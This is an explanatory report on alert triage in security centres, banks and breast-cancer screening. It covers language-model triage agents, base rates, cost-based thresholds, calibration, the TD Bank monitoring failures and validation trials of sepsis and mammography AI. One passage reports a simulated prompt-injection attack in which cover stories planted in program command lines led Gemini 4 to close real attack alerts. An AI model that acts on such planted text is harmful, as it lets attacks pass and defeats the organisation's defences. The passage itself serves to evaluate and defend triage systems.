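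So the better detection probably comes from how the Strategist searches and from its instructions, which the researchers adjusted on 170 other alerts from the same network. The instructions say that closing a real attack is the worse mistake and that finding nothing does not prove an alert harmless. They also say that with scans, the alert itself is often the only evidence, which applies to nearly every attack alert in this test. A centre on a tight budget could try similar instructions with a single agent first.

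AIDA also escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At the simplified centre's volume of 50,000 alerts a day, the same rate would mean about 590 false alarms, and the daily bill would be about $5,500.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested another way to divide the work among agents, using investigation records from real security centres. One agent picks which of seven checklists apply to an alert, others work through them, and a last one writes the verdict. If any checklist leads to escalation, the system escalates. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78 on F1, against 0.66 for a single agent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. The reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, down from 24.9% for the single agent, but their definition, read literally, counts alerts wrongly judged harmless, which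 would be misses. CORTEX used 5.7 times as much text as the single agent and took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and better models have come out since. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five open-weight models on the 300-alert subset. The small Qwen3.5 9B got the same score as GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts, while Gemma4 31B caught all of them but raised about 31 false alarms. On a second simulated network with more varied attacks, AIDA with GPT-4.1 caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. Nobody has yet published results for AIDA on a real company's logs.

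Newer models do very well when someone else has already collected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models each alert with a recording of the network traffic around it. GPT-5 classified 98% of 100 alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. Each model found four of the five attacks in a second set.

Even Gemini 4, a model from late 2026, closed alerts for real attacks in Canale's simulation. Earlier filters had detected 39 attacks and were raising 32.7 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day but closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. With tools to investigate further, it missed 9 attacks and let through 9.3 false alarms a day. The 25 security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described a similar change, worrying less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegated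 more to language models.

Agents are vulnerable in a way that a plain count is not, because they read text an attacker may have written. Canale let a simulated attacker put cover stories in places like a program's command line, for example that a maintenance team had authorised the program for an urgent fix. These stories led Gemini 4 to close 4 of 24 attack cases that it would otherwise have escalated.

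Limiting which alerts the model could close helped. In a fuller system with better filters in front, Canale sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close the others only when its reported confidence was at least 90%. In three simulated runs, the model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three new runs, it missed 4 of 23. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

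### An agent on real tickets

Few studies have measured how agents perform in the field, and those studies are small. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou for a February 2026 workshop, describes an agent they used at a university security centre where they worked as junior analysts. The agent pulled logs from several tools, checked addresses against public threat databases, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a report for the analyst to check. They handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent.

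The agent was quicker on seven of the eight tickets, and the researchers put the average saving at about 40%. The times in their paper add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a 36% saving. But they handled each ticket both ways, so they already knew the answer the second time. The agent saved 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but only 4% on the four they did with the agent first. On first attempts alone, the average was about 16 minutes per ticket by hand and 10 with the agent, though the tickets were different. The researchers acknowledge that they built the tool themselves, so an ordinary analyst might save less time.

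One ticket shows why they kept a person in charge. An alert warned of an attack that used a command called REVERSE against a web server's database. The agent judged the alert malicious based on its label and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended disconnecting the server. The analyst told it to look at the traffic, which was a request for an ordinary picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

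### The order of the filters

Cost largely determines the order of the filters. In Canale's simulation, a language model cost at least a thousand times more per decision than all the earlier filters combined, so it came last. On a typical day, rules and anomaly detectors reduced 422,509 events to 4,732 signals. Adding up the signals for each person and machine then left 85 alerts for the model.

The earlier filters also affected how many attacks the last one kept. When the earlier filter added up signals separately for each person or machine, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks. When it used tuned rules and also passed risk between linked people, devices and programs, Gemini 4 kept 67%, with the same number of false alarms. A centre whose agent misses attacks should therefore check what reaches the agent before paying for a better model.

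## Setting the threshold: rare events, costs and available staff

Any organisation that filters alerts has to choose how suspicious an alert must look before an analyst sees it. The best threshold depends on how rare real cases are and how much harm each kind of error does, but in practice organisations often set it according to how many analysts they have.

### Why most escalated alerts are false alarms

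Sensitivity is the chance that a detector flags a real alert, but an analyst who opens a flagged alert needs the reverse, the chance that it is real. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the two. Call the base rate b. Real alerts that the detector flags make up b × sensitivity of all alerts, and false alarms make up (1 − b) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first by the sum of both gives:

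share of flagged alerts that are real = (b × sensitivity) ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

The simplified centre receives 50,000 alerts a day, 5 of them real, so b is 0.01%. Suppose its filter has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99%, which sounds excellent. On an average day it would sort the alerts like this:

| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 4.85 | 499.95 | 504.8 |
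| Closed | 0.15 | 49,495.05 | 49,495.2 |

Analysts get about 505 alerts, and fewer than 1 in 100 are real. The filter closes about one real alert a week, so the centre misses about one attack a week if each real alert comes from a separate attack.

Raising the filter's sensitivity to 100% would only increase the share of real alerts in the analysts' queue from 0.96% to 0.99%. For half the escalated alerts to be real, the filter could raise only about five false alarms a day, which requires a specificity of about 99.99%.

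Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied Bayes' rule to the detection of computer break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records. Based on research on power stations and paper mills, Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, a share that security analysts' queues now far exceed.

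At such low base rates, a filter's overall accuracy and the percentage of its closed alerts that are harmless are almost useless as measures of its performance. A filter that closed every alert unread would score 99.99% on both.

With the same error rates, a larger share of alerts are correct where real cases are more common. In English breast screening, where about 9 women per 1,000 have cancer, a detector with 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct for about 47% of the women it flagged. Running filters one after another helps for the same reason. The first filter raises the share of real cases from 0.01% to about 1%. A second filter with the same error rates would cut the queue to about 10 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, but would double the misses to about two a week. These figures assume that the two filters' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if both use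 the same logs.

### What a review is worth

To judge whether 505 alerts a day is too many, the centre has to put a price on its errors. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, c the cost of a review and L the loss that a review would avert if the alert is real. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × L, while reviewing it costs c whether it is real or not. Reviewing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

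p × L > c, which means p > c ÷ L

If a review costs $20 and would avert a loss of $200,000, the cut-off is 0.01%. This happens to equal the base rate, so reviewing all 50,000 alerts would only break even, costing $1 million a day and averting five losses worth $1 million in total. With the filter, the centre spends about $10,000 a day on reviews and averts $970,000 in losses.

L is usually smaller than the full cost of an attack. Suppose an attack would cost $500,000, half the damage is done before anyone opens the alert, and analysts recognise four real alerts in five. L is then $200,000, the average loss averted by reviewing a real alert. L also varies between machines, so one cut-off for the whole network makes little sense. The cut-off is 0.001% for a records server with an L of $2 million, and 1% for a lobby screen with an L of $2,000.

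Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use another version of the rule:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The two versions agree if the cost of a miss is L − c, because closing a real alert saves the cost of reviewing it. In a simulation, Chowdhury and Tanvir made a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 9.1%. They report that their method reduced costs by orders of magnitude compared with simulated analysts who escalated only at scores of 70% or more. However, they scored the method with the same costs they had used to set the cut-off, so it was almost certain to do better.

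They also added a safeguard that escalates any alert scoring between 45% and 55%, on the grounds that the model is unsure. With a cut-off of 9.1%, those alerts go to an analyst anyway. The hard choices are near the cut-off, which may be well below 50% when misses are much worse than false alarms.

This rule covers only the choice between reviewing an alert and closing it. A system that can also disconnect a machine by itself needs a second threshold for that action, normally a much higher one.

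### When the staff run out first

The cost rule assumes that the centre can always buy another review for $20. Suppose instead that its team can read only 500 alerts a day. The team then reads the 500 highest-scoring alerts, and the score of the 500th becomes the cut-off, whatever threshold the cost rule gives.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, or 18 alerts per analyst per day. At that rate, even 500 alerts a day would need 28 analysts. In one of the paper's scenarios, a set of conventional rules raises about 533,000 alerts a day, which would need almost 30,000 analysts. The volumes are hypothetical, but the paper reasonably argues that analysts facing such queues end up picking cases arbitrarily, which biases what they find.

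Managers can still use the cost rule to estimate what the staff shortage costs. Suppose the 500th alert, the last one staff have time to review, has a 0.2% chance of being real. Reviewing it costs $20 and averts an expected loss of $400, so the alerts just below it are probably worth reviewing too. Another analyst could review 18 of them a day, which would cost $360 and avert up to $7,200 in expected losses. A manager who records the score of the last alert reviewed each day can use those scores to argue for more staff.

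A cut-off set by capacity also shifts with alert volume, without anyone deciding to change it. If the volume doubles to 100,000 alerts, the same team reads only the top 0.5% instead of the top 1%, and misses attacks it would have caught the day before. With a fixed threshold, about 1,000 alerts would pass the threshold and the backlog would grow. An attacker can deliberately cause such a surge by triggering noisy alerts elsewhere.

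### Calibration

A centre can apply the cost rule only if its model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often alerts turn out to be real. For example, one in ten of the alerts scored at 10% should be real. Raw scores are often not calibrated, but a centre can still use them to rank alerts if they put the alerts in the right order.

Developers might train a detector on equal numbers of real and harmless alerts, because a model learns little from data with one real alert in 10,000. Its scores would then fit a setting where half of all alerts are real. The simplified centre can correct them by multiplying the odds by the true ratio of real to harmless alerts, 1 to 9,999. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. A score of 50% becomes 0.01%, exactly the cut-off from the cost rule. A centre that applied that cut-off to the raw scores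 would escalate almost every alert.

Where the source of the error is less clear, developers can fit a correction to past cases. Chowdhury and Tanvir converted raw scores into observed rates with an S-shaped curve for one model and a rising step function for another. Neither correction can move a lower-scored alert above a higher-scored one, so calibration doesn't help a team that only reads the top 500. A model also needs recalibrating at a new site, where the base rate may be different.

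Calibration is almost impossible to check at very low probabilities. If one in 10,000 alerts near the cut-off is real, analysts would have to review about 100,000 of them to see ten real ones, which would take the whole team 200 days. A cut-off of 0.01% is therefore a rough guide at best.

A language model's reported confidence is also a score, and it may not be calibrated. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 could close an alert if it reported at least 90% confidence. Even if that confidence were calibrated, the rule would accept up to a 10% chance of closing a real attack, 1,000 times the cut-off above. A centre can rank alerts by this score, but has to find the right threshold by testing.

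### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting, which practitioners proposed in 2018, adds up the scores of alerts about one user or machine, much as Canale's method does, and alerts an analyst only if the total is high. Security teams have reported large gains, though only anecdotally. One team said the share of its alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%.

In September 2026, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues published the first systematic test of risk-based alerting, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They turned the method into a ranking so that a team of any size could start with the highest-scoring alerts. Each alert's score combined five factors: the severity set by the rule's author, the number of alerts about the same machine at around the same time, the number of different kinds among them, how rare the scored alert's own kind is, and how irregularly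 that kind appears.

They measured each ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are averages over eight sets of alerts:

| Ranking by | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Severity | 0.72 |
| Number of alerts within a minute | 0.81 |
| Number of different kinds within an hour | 0.87 |
| All five signs | 0.92 |
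| All five signs, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

The researchers tested the combined rankings on each set using weights derived from the other seven. Rarity and irregularity alone did no better than chance. Ranking by rarity fails when an attack triggers so many alerts that they become common. In one set, where 98% of the alerts came from the attack, it put the alerts in almost exactly the wrong order.

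The set with the lowest base rate had 44 real alerts among 9,186. A team that could read only the top tenth would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 if it had ranked the alerts by severity. However, that base rate was almost 50 times that of the simplified centre. There, the top tenth would be 5,000 alerts, ten times as many as the team can read. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth recorded a real company's ordinary activity, plus an attack staged by the researchers.

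The last row of the table shows a more serious limitation. The best results use alerts from both before and after the event, so a good score takes about half an hour. Without that wait, the combined ranking is barely better than ranking by severity. Half an hour would have been acceptable in the Illinois attack, where the response took hours, but it is too slow for automatic blocking. An attacker who knows about the method can also spread an attack over a period longer than the time window.

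Still, the method is very cheap to run. It processed 413 alerts a second on a desktop computer, or about 36 million a day, while the AIDA agents would cost the simplified centre about $5,500 a day. Uetz and colleagues rightly argue that more expensive methods, including language models, should have to outperform it first.

### Transaction monitoring in banks

Banks have to look for money laundering as well as fraud, and report it to the authorities. They call the rules in their monitoring software "scenarios".

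The base rate depends on whether the bank counts transactions or accounts. *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (2025), a report by the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, describes an experiment with artificial data on 1.8 million accounts. Its designers used expert advice and existing statistics to make 0.04% of transactions and 1% of accounts illicit. Scoring whole accounts therefore starts from a base rate 25 times higher than scoring transactions. Security centres seek a similar gain when they add up alerts for each machine.

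The experiment also set its threshold by volume, flagging the riskiest 1% of accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. Because there were as many flagged accounts as illicit ones, about 44% of the flagged accounts were illicit too. When banks also had an analysis of payments across the whole system, they found 12% more illicit accounts, or about 49% of the total.

*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), a review, contrasts false positives of over 95% under conventional rules with less than 3% for one machine-learning system. These figures probably measure different things. The 95% looks like the share of alerts that are false, and the 3% looks like the share of harmless payments that are flagged. If 0.04% of payments were illicit, and a system caught all of them but also flagged 3% of the harmless ones, almost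 99% of its alerts would be false.

In *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, reports that a global bank monitoring over a billion transactions a month used AI to cut false positives by 60% and detect two to four times as much suspicious activity. If 95 of every 100 alerts had been false before, this would leave 38 false alarms and 10 to 20 real ones, so roughly a fifth to a third of alerts would be real. The regulator gives no underlying counts, and it aims to encourage other banks to adopt AI. A digital bank in the same publication reduced its alerts by 25%, largely by using image recognition to reject suspicious applicants before they could open an account.

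*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) gives counts for a smaller example, a month of live use by three analysts looking for money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money). The old rules produced 211 alerts a month, of which 61% were worthwhile. The new system produced 302, of which 89% were worthwhile. That works out at about 269 useful alerts instead of 129, and 33 false alarms instead of 82. The old rules' false-alarm rate of 39% was already far below the usual 95% figure, and neither system's percentage shows how many mules both systems missed.

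### How TD Bank kept its alerts down

A bank can also reduce its alerts by excluding transactions from monitoring. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did this with an ordinary rule-based system, according to the charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024). From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92% of its transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, out of automated monitoring, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main US clearing network. Those payments could not trigger an alert at any threshold, and no measure of how well the scenarios worked would have revealed the gap.

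Managers followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets should not grow from year to year. The bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine between 2014 and late 2022. For transactions with high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives".

Some thresholds were so high that they could hardly catch anything. In 2020 the bank added payments made through Zelle, a mobile payment service, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank limited personal Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days.

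A standard check would have exposed such problems. Analysts review cases from just below a threshold to see whether the bank should have reported any. If enough were reportable, the bank lowers the threshold. In 2018, after another US bank got into trouble for dropping this check, a senior TD Bank compliance executive assured an oversight committee that TD Bank ran it for every scenario. From 2018 to 2022, TD Bank ran the check for one of about 40 scenarios.

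The bank also had too few people to read the alerts it did produce. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the rules on money laundering, describes long backlogs from 2016 to 2019. In 2022 the bank had fewer compliance staff than in 2020, while the number of alerts kept rising. TD Bank has neither admitted nor denied the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty pleas.

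In terms of the cost rule, TD Bank counted c carefully but treated L as zero. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let US banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas. This is sensible, since reviewing every payment equally wastes most of the effort. But a bank that monitors some payments less closely should keep reviewing samples of them, or it won't know whether they are actually lower-risk.

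## Testing the system before it affects anyone

An organisation can run four kinds of test before it relies on a system. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Running them in that order makes sense because the organisation can skip the more expensive tests if the system fails a cheap one.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | The system processes old cases with known outcomes | Whether it ranks real cases above harmless ones | How it copes with current data |
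| Outside validation | People other than the developer repeat the test on another organisation's cases | Whether the results carry over to a new place | Whether they carry over to yours |
| Shadow running | The system processes live cases, but its output affects nothing | How many alerts it raises, and whether the threshold still fits | What people would do with the output |
| Controlled trial | Chance decides which cases the system handles | Its effect on outcomes, including through the people who use it | Very rare harms, or the effect of a later version |

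### Cases with no known answer

To count misses, a tester has to know which cases were real, and most organisations know this only for cases that someone examined. If a security centre closes an alert unread and the attack never comes to light, its records list the alert as harmless. A new filter that closes the same kind of alert will then appear to be right, so its measured miss rate will be too low. Incomplete records can also make a new system look worse than it is, because a real attack that only the new system flags will count as a false alarm.

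The effect can be large. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms (breast X-rays) from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They used 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include each woman's next screening:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share that the AI had flagged |
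|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between that screening and the next | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A test that counted only the cancers found at the screening would have put the AI's sensitivity at 91.3%. With the full follow-up, it was 54.1%, still better than the first human reader's 43.7%. The 54.1% probably understates how well the AI detects visible cancers, since some of the later cancers were not yet visible at the screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 cancers that had appeared between screenings in a Swiss programme. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier images could see signs of cancer in only 37 cases.

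Waiting works for cancer because most serious cases eventually become apparent. A computer break-in or a money laundering scheme may never be discovered, which leaves two other ways to get answers.

One way to find misses is to review a sample of the alerts the system closed. The simplified centre's filter closes about 49,500 alerts a day, of which an average of 0.15 are real, so analysts would have to review about 330,000 closed alerts on average to find one miss. Sampling mostly from just below the threshold, as banks are supposed to do, finds misses faster but overlooks any that the system scored very low.

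The other method is to stage attacks, so that the testers know which events are attacks. This takes much less work, but it covers only attacks the testers thought of. Canale's tuned rules, for example, did far worse on attack types added after the tuning.

### How many real cases a test needs

Suppose a filter catches all n real attacks in a test. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero, because the filter may have been lucky. The chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

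(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the statistical rule of three, a filter must catch about 100 real attacks without missing any to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 3%. If each of the simplified centre's five real alerts a day comes from a separate attack, that takes 20 days, during which the centre receives a million alerts. The testers need to know the correct answer for every alert, because the filter may miss the same attacks that people failed to recognise. A team that reads 500 alerts a day would need 2,000 days to check them all.

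A good filter can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1%, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attacks. After one miss, the testers can only say that the rate is below about 4.7%. To show that it is below 3%, they would have to extend the test to nearly 160 attacks in total without a second miss.

The rule also assumes the cases are independent, but alerts from the same attack are not. All the real alerts in the Illinois records come from three attacks, and a filter that caught all three could still have a true miss rate of up to 63%. The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH have the same weakness because nearly all of them came from two rules.

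False alarms are far easier to measure than misses. Harmless alerts are plentiful, and analysts read every alert that the filter escalates, so a few days of data give a good estimate. This is probably one reason vendors quote reductions in false alarms much more often than miss rates.

### Outside validation: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

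In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using data from nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Michigan team found 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all patients, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Since 7% of the stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight flagged patients had it.

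Part of the gap arose because Epic had used billing codes to define real sepsis cases. One of the researchers called this imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The timing of the model's predictions also mattered. Its inputs included antibiotics, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model appeared accurate if the researchers counted predictions that were too late to be useful because they came after tests or treatment for sepsis.

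Any test on past data can go wrong like this. For each input, the tester should ask whether it would have been in the record when the alert was needed. In a security centre, the suspect inputs are the fields that analysts fill in after opening an investigation.

A single outside validation isn't enough either. Tests of the first version at various hospitals produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

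Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
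| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But the hospitals' thresholds differ so much that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would presumably catch far fewer than 60% of cases.

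The last row is easy to overlook. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. The 60% sensitivity at Michigan therefore applies to only 70% of the sepsis cases there, so the model caught about 42% of all cases.

The missing-answer problem also remains. The researchers' definition of sepsis requires orders for antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection), so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a miss. The hospitals were also already using the alerts, so an alert could prompt a doctor to place the orders that made the case count as sepsis.

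Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, nobody sees the output, so it cannot influence the answers. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way in 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, with the scores hidden from doctors and nurses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares those scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Of 198,494 hospital visits, the definitions counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 as sepsis, and the AUROCs were 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. An organisation should therefore choose its definition of a real case before it sees any results, or it will be tempted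 to pick the one that makes the model look best.

Google's mammography system shows what shadow running can catch. On past images, it had higher sensitivity than the first reader and almost the same specificity (94.3% against the reader's 95.2%). From November 2023 to February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016.

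After about two weeks, the researchers found that the system was flagging far too many women. It would have recalled 11.3% at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, against 4.7% for first readers at both services. They were aiming for a rate at most two percentage points above the first readers', so the second service was still well outside the target.

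The system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images. But over the eight years, the services had acquired newer X-ray machines and the human readers had become more selective. In the old data, the system already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Only 4,692 of the 115,973 past cases came from the newer machine, so the problem hardly affected the average. Testers should break down their results by equipment and site, and look most closely at whatever is about to become more common.

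Shadow running also exposed ordinary obstacles. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed passed cases between readers on paper, and the national screening software could not accept an AI's result automatically.

The live cases revealed little about missed cancers. They included only 73 known cancers, and any that both the readers and the AI had missed might not appear for years. The researchers had to rely on the recall rate, which measures how often a system flags a case but not whether it is right to. The live cases also didn't show how radiologists would behave when they could see the AI's output.

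### A randomised trial: MASAI

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested AI in routine breast screening, where it affected women's care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. It did so after the X-rays, so neither the women nor the staff who took the images could influence the choice. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group worked:

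1. The AI, version 1.7 of a product called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas once they had looked at the images for themselves.
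4. The radiologists decided whom to recall. Their instructions for roughly the riskiest 1% were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The AI software failed on several hundred examinations, which were then read in the standard way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group. This was the right choice, because software also fails in everyday use and a buyer needs to know how the whole arrangement performs.

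| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row comes from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next screening is due, or within two years if there is no next screening.

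Comparing the rates of interval cancers in a randomised trial is a way round the missing-answer problem. Some interval cancers are misses and others are new, fast-growing tumours, and it is often hard to tell which is which. Researchers don't have to tell them apart in a randomised trial, because new tumours should be about equally common in both groups. Any difference in the rates therefore comes from the screening or from chance. But interval cancers are so rare that the trial needed 100,000 women, followed for at least two years.

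### What "non-inferior" means

The MASAI researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. This is a non-inferiority test, meaning a test of whether a method is no worse than another by more than a set margin. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI (a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18). The AI narrowly passed, because the top of that interval is below 1.20.

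The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which would be about three extra interval cancers for every 10,000 women. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) still listed as a key takeaway that AI "reduced interval cancers", even though the same article quoted the researchers' warning that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

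A 20% margin also allows for a much larger percentage rise in overlooked cancers. If the share in Subelack and colleagues' Swiss data applied in Sweden, only about 29 of the roughly 93 interval cancers in the standard group would have been visible at screening. An 18% rise would mean about 17 more interval cancers. If all of these had been visible at screening, the number of visible cancers that radiologists overlooked would have risen by more than half. The trial gives no sign that this happened, but it can't quite exclude it.

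The AI group's sensitivity was significantly higher, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial was not designed to measure deaths or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

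Even so, this is very good evidence by the standards of the field. MASAI supports the conclusion that a screening programme can use AI to nearly halve the reading without missing many more cancers. That is enough for a programme that is short of radiologists, even without proof that AI is better.

The trial supports its finding only for the arrangement it tested. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines, and at least one of 16 radiologists read each examination. In a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, in which nobody read the low-risk images, AI-supported screening did not meet the test for non-inferiority. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, calculates an average across MASAI and two other trials but advises against using it, because the three trials addressed different questions.

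Software also changes faster than it can be tested in trials. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past images from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version). A clinic that installs an update should at least repeat the test on past data and the shadow running.

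A security centre would struggle to copy MASAI. If it sent a random half of its alerts through a new filter with a 3% miss rate, the filter would miss about one real alert every two weeks. It would take over three years to collect as many misses as there were interval cancers in MASAI's standard group, and the centre would never discover many of them. Missed staged attacks are a more realistic outcome measure. The centre could still randomly assign live alerts to the filters and compare the analysts' workload and speed.

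### When the users choose: PRAIM

Germany's PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, more than four times as many as MASAI (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to read it with the AI software or their usual software.

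The radiologists' choices made the two groups different. The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tags in the case list before opening an examination. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. Suspicious cases therefore tended to end up in the group without AI.

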